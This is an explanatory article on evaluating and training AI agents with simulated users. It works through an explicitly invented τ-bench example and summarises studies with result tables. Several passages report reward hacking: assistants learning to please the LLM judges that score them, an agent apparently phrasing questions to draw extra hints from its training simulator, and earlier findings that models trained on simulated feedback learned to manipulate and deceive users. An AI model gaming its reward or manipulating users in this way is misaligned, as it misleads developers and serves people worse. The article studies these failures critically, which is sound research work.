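Suppose simulated users give agents A, B and C success rates of 78%, 70% and 55% on τ-bench's 165 tasks. The developer divides the tasks by domain and difficulty, counting a task as easy if the agents usually complete it with several different simulators. They then draw 10 tasks at random from each of the four groups. Two people attempt each task with each agent, which makes 40 × 2 × 3 = 240 conversations. These are some invented results:

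| Group | Tasks in the full test | A's successes | B's successes | C's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, easy | 80 | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Shop, hard | 35 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Airline, easy | 25 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Airline, hard | 25 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The sample contains a larger share of hard tasks than the full test does, so the developer has to weight each group by its size. For A, this gives

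(80 × 0.80 + 35 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.70 + 25 × 0.25) / 165 = 61.7%

B's weighted success rate is 61.2% and C's is 36.8%. The margin of error for the difference between two agents is about 16 points, so C is very likely the worst of the three, as it was with simulators. A and B differ by only 0.5 points, but that margin is too wide to rule out the eight-point lead A had with simulators. Testing for a lead of that size would take about four times as many conversations with both A and B. B did better than A on the hard tasks, which could also be chance, but is a good reason to use some of the extra conversations on those tasks.

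The people and the simulators must use the same version of each agent, and the same program must score both sets of conversations. The developer should assign people to agents at random without telling them which one they have, and show them only what a customer would see. Participants should resemble the agent's customers in language, dialect and age. They should be free to give up, and the results should include the conversations they abandon, because removing these would make customers look more patient than they are.

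People fill in a short survey at the end, and a model fills in the same survey for the simulated conversations. Comparing the ratings with the success rates shows whether both favour the same agent. If the developer then uses the human conversations to improve the simulator, the next check needs new people and new tasks.

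## Testing what an agent learns from a simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to train agents, and a realistic simulator is worth building for this purpose only if the resulting agent serves people better. The direct test is to train copies of one agent with different simulators, keep everything else the same, and have people use the trained agents. Suh and colleagues did this for chat assistants in May 2026.

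### One assistant, four training partners

They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, each with a different simulated user. All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first was an ordinary prompted simulator that wrote all its own messages. The second took its opening message from a real WildChat conversation, and the third did the same but also received a random persona. The fourth was fine-tuned on 268,636 WildChat conversations and also began with a real opening message.

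In each practice conversation, the simulated user sent up to five messages. Two LLM judges scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10 using a fixed rubric, and GRPO used the average as the reward. Unlike the assistant, the judges were given the user's intent, so they could check whether the assistant had worked it out. Since the judges, rubric and starting model were the same in every training run, differences between the trained assistants should come from the simulators. Chance may also play a part, because Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant with each simulator.

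They then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there.

| Assistants compared | First assistant's win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
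| Trained with prompted user, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with prompted user | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training the assistant with the prompted user made no difference that participants could detect, but it raised the judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the assistant talked to the prompted user. Participants often found this assistant's replies stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and engaged, though some thought it wrote too much.

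Participants always chose between two replies to the same conversation. When one assistant gave a poor reply, the conversation usually continued from the other's better reply, so the first assistant didn't have to continue from its own mistake. The difference between the assistants might have been larger if each had held its own conversations.

The study also leaves out the two better prompted simulators. Besides its training, the fine-tuned simulator had another advantage over the plain prompted one, because it used real opening messages. Suh and colleagues' other test, WildBench, helps to separate the effect of the training from that of the opening messages. It consists of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant has to write the last reply. Three models that took no part in the training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

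| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) | Win rate against the untrained assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – |
| Prompted | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Prompted, real opening message | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Prompted, real opening message and persona | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5 | 68.4 |

Replacing the plain prompted user with the fine-tuned one raised the share of requirements met by 7.9 points. Using the real opening message alone raised it by 3.0 points, so fine-tuning probably accounts for most, but not all, of the improvement. WildBench's conversations also come from WildChat, so the fine-tuned simulator was trained on users much like those in the test. This makes the human study more important, because its participants came from elsewhere.

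### When the choice of simulator matters

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user outscored the one trained with the plain prompted user by the most in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no clear difference in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve them. Their human study covered only writing, so the 58.1% win rate is probably higher than it would be for a typical mix of requests.

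Using a larger model for the prompted simulator helped little. Replacing the original 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, even with real opening messages and personas. Fine-tuned simulators improved more, from 60.7% to 64.8%, when their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. A larger model can learn more of the variety in human messages when it trains on them, while a more capable chat model that is only prompted writes more fluently without becoming more like a user.

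Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not met in training. One of these had learned from a separate set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. These are the judges' scores out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with prompted user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
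| Fine-tuned on separate conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training partner would see scores of 88.5 and 82.5 and pick the wrong assistant. Testing with unfamiliar simulators corrects that mistake. The gap also widened as conversations went on, because every assistant did worse in later turns with the fine-tuned user, but an assistant trained with a prompted user declined faster.

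However, these tests also overstate the gains from training. When tested with either fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the prompted user scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, although people had no preference between them. The same judges had supplied the reward during training, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly.

### Training agents with MIMESIS

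Phan and colleagues used their simulator, MIMESIS-9B, to train agents on a wider range of interactive tasks. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, using GRPO and the same task rewards. They then tested both in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither agent had met. A third agent trained with MIMESIS also learned from coaching notes. Averaged over the nine simulated users, the agents scored 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5, 29.54 with MIMESIS, and 31.09 with MIMESIS and coaching. The size of each gain, in points, depended on who played the user in the test:

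| Simulated user in the test | Gain from replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS | Further gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 4.25 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46 | 2.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.55 | 0.21 |
| OSIM-8B | 3.59 | 0.45 |
| HumanLM-8B | 3.71 | 1.86 |
| Mean of all nine | 3.44 | 1.55 |

Training with MIMESIS produced the better agent whichever simulator played the user in the test. The average gain was about 3.4 points both with the five general-purpose models and with the four models built for simulation, so the agent's improvement wasn't limited to conversations with simulators that resemble MIMESIS.

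The coaching notes use the private thought that MIMESIS writes before each message. Suppose the simulated user asks for a hotel and the agent lists ten. The user's private thought is "I only wanted something cheap near the station", but its message is "ok, any others?" After the conversation, a coach model reads the exchange along with that thought, and might write a note advising the agent to ask about price and location first.

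The agent doesn't write a new reply. Instead, training compares how probable each token of the original reply is with the note in view, p₁, and without it, p₀. The token's weight is

w = σ(β(log p₁ − log p₀))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the weight is. When β is 1, this simplifies to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀). A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 with the note gets a weight of 0.8, while one that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets 0.2. Alongside the usual GRPO update, training makes each token more likely in proportion to its weight. Even the worst token gets a small push upward, so a note can favour the good parts of a reply but never directly discourages the bad ones. Once training is over, the agent works without notes.

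Coaching improved the score with all nine simulated users, by between 0.21 and 2.57 points. The agent learns to satisfy whatever preferences appear in the simulated thoughts, so coaching relies on MIMESIS generating preferences that match those of real users.

All nine testers were simulators, and Phan and colleagues have not tested whether the gains carry over to people. Suh and colleagues' assistant trained with the prompted user shows that they might not. The nine results are also not fully independent, because a lucky training run would raise an agent's score with every tester. Because GPT-5.5 was the only alternative training partner, the experiment can't show which part of MIMESIS's training helped, or whether a simulator fine-tuned on chat logs alone would have done as well.

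### Letting the simulated user give the reward

An LLM judge adds computation to training because it has to read and score every conversation. Naous and colleagues trained simulators that rate the assistant from 1 to 5 before each message, and these ratings can serve as the reward instead.

To try this, they trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma simulator. The reward came either from a separate judge with 14 billion parameters or from the simulator's own ratings, averaged over the conversation. They tested the assistants on WildBench:

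| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met (%) | Computing operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.78 | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.79 | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Own ratings | 40.52 | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned on messages | Judge | 40.59 | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned on evaluations and messages | Judge | 41.08 | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned on evaluations and messages | Own ratings | 41.44 | 2.45 |

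The assistant did as well when trained on the simulator's own ratings as when trained on the judge's, with 45% of the computation. That figure covers only the reinforcement learning run, not fine-tuning the simulator or having Gemini write the evaluations the simulator learned from. Using a smaller judge to save computation worked poorly. When Naous and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters, the best assistant met only 34.82% of the requirements.

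The choice of simulator mattered much less here than in Suh and colleagues' experiment. When the judge supplied the reward, the best fine-tuned simulator beat the prompted one by 1.3 points. The gap was 4.9 points in the closest comparison from the earlier study, where both simulators also began with real messages. One likely reason is that Naous and colleagues' practice conversations had only three user messages, and Suh and colleagues found that the simulators' effects diverge as a conversation goes on.

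Using the simulated user's opinion as the reward risks teaching the assistant to please the simulator without helping it. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to limit the user's thoughts to what a person could notice at a glance, such as the format, the length, and whether the reply answers every part of the question. This is a fair description of how people read, since most users can't check every fact, but a reward based on it rates a confident, well-formatted falsehood the same as a correct answer. Suh and colleagues point to earlier research in which models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive those users.

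The WildBench results are somewhat reassuring because a different judge checked the replies against separate requirements and found a large improvement. But Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people either. A developer who uses simulated ratings should have someone check the facts in a sample of highly rated replies.

### Agents that learn a simulator's habits

An agent can exploit a simulated user even when the user's opinion doesn't count towards the reward. The blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives the example of an agent that finds wording that makes the simulator cooperate but that a person would ignore. Reinforcement learning will find such wording if it leads to a high reward.

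*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for this problem. The reward depended on whether the agent left the database in the right state, so flattering the customer would not increase it. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0.1, the model nearly always chooses the most probable word and so tends to answer a question the same way every time, while at 1.0 its answers vary more.

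The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards, and did so sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The low-temperature agent's score on shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high with DeepSeek, the training simulator, as the customer, so testing only with DeepSeek would have missed the decline. The agent trained at the higher temperature held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

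Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned to phrase questions in ways that drew extra hints from DeepSeek. They don't show an example of such a question. The agent may have become used to one customer's way of talking, which would also explain the results. The test customer was also a language model, so the fall in the score is direct evidence of poor transfer to a new simulator but only indirect evidence of poor transfer to people.

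The same caution applies to their best agent's 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench. They trained that agent at the higher temperature, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and testing. Several of the models they compare the agent with, including GPT-5 at 80.0%, were tested with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer instead.

Raising the temperature helps only partly, because a model can word the same cooperative answer in many ways. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tried two stronger remedies in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. In the first, the simulator writes out a range of possible replies with their probabilities and then draws one, which makes unusual behaviour more common. In the second, the agent trains with a group of simulators that are also learning, so no single habit keeps working for long. Compared with training on one fixed simulator, the first method improved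 success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% and the second by up to 14%. Yu and colleagues report a similar gain in a study with real users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that agents trained with its varied, evolved personas had 17% more success with difficult user behaviour they had not met in training. A live study of those agents also suggested an improvement, but was too small to establish whether people benefit.

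Overfitting also makes it hard to rank simulators as training partners. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a small agent practised τ²-bench's shop tasks with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model simulating the customer. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller simulator and 8.8 for the larger. Each agent was trained only once and there were 34 test tasks, so the exact figures mean little. But testing with only one of the simulators would have made that one seem the better training partner.

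### Whether cheaper measures predict the result

The full test requires a reinforcement learning run for every simulator and then a study with people. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 participants for each pair of assistants, which gave a margin of error of about four points. Halving that margin would take about 360 per pair. They had five assistants, including the untrained one, so comparing all ten pairs at the same precision as the original study would have taken about 900 people. They describe the test as expensive and ask for cheaper measures that predict its result.

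Perplexity is the cheapest candidate, since it requires only a set of human messages and no training of assistants. Two studies measured it for simulators that they also used in training, with a separate judge supplying the reward:

| Study | Simulated user | Perplexity | Requirements met by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tuned, 7B | 4.85 | 60.7 |
| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tuned, 14B | 4.22 | 61.5 |
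| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tuned, 32B | 4.01 | 64.8 |
| Naous and colleagues | Prompted, 4B | 17.48 | 39.79 |
| Naous and colleagues | Fine-tuned on messages, 4B | 4.05 | 40.59 |
| Naous and colleagues | Fine-tuned on evaluations and messages, 4B | 3.65 | 41.08 |

In both studies, the simulator with lower perplexity trained the better assistant, but the size of the drop in perplexity was a poor guide to the size of the benefit. In Naous and colleagues' study, perplexity fell from 17.48 to 4.05 and the assistant scored 0.8 points higher. In Suh and colleagues' study, perplexity fell only from 4.22 to 4.01, but the assistant scored 3.3 points higher. Several of the differences between assistants could be due to chance.

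A simulator's agreement with human ratings also seems to be a weak guide to what an assistant learns from it. Naous and colleagues' simulator trained on evaluations agreed with human ratings better than the prompted one did, but assistants trained with each simulator's ratings as the reward ended up only 0.9 points apart.

How completely a simulated user states its intent may matter less in training than in testing. In Gul and colleagues' tests, Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator left out more of its intent than prompted frontier models did, yet people preferred the assistant trained with it. An assistant can learn from a user who leaves things out, as long as the reward doesn't penalize it for lacking information it couldn't get. Missing details would probably do more harm in tasks with a single correct outcome, such as τ-bench's.

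MIMESIS-9B beat GPT-5.5 on all four fidelity benchmarks that Phan and colleagues ran, and training with it also produced the better agent. With only two simulators, there is no way to tell which benchmark predicted the difference between the agents, and that difference was measured with simulated testers.

WildBench has the best record so far, although it replaces only the human study, and the assistants must still be trained. It ranked Suh and colleagues' three assistants in the same order as people did, but showed larger differences between them. For example, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time on WildBench and 58.1% of the time with people. Three assistants are a small sample, and WildBench doesn't cover agents that call tools on a customer's behalf.

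Predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a simulator is useful for training. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes learned simulators that accurately predicted held-out recordings of a four-legged robot but were useless for training it to walk. None of the 10,000 recorded data points included a fall, so the simulators almost never predicted one. The walking policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 practice episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation.

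A simulated user can have the same gap if its training logs contain few customers who give up or lose their temper. The problem is likely to be milder, because a language model's other training text includes annoyed customers. Meshi and colleagues' simulators, for instance, showed more frustration with a bad recommender even when the shopping data they were trained on came only from a good one. But the agent changes throughout training and may start behaving in ways that no one in the logs had to respond to.

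Suh and colleagues suggest starting practice conversations partway through real ones and simulating only the next few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the agent may not learn habits that help later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question early on. Developers could also let people use the partly trained agent from time to time and retrain the simulator on those conversations. This takes some of the human time that simulation was meant to save, but it also shows whether people find the agent any better.
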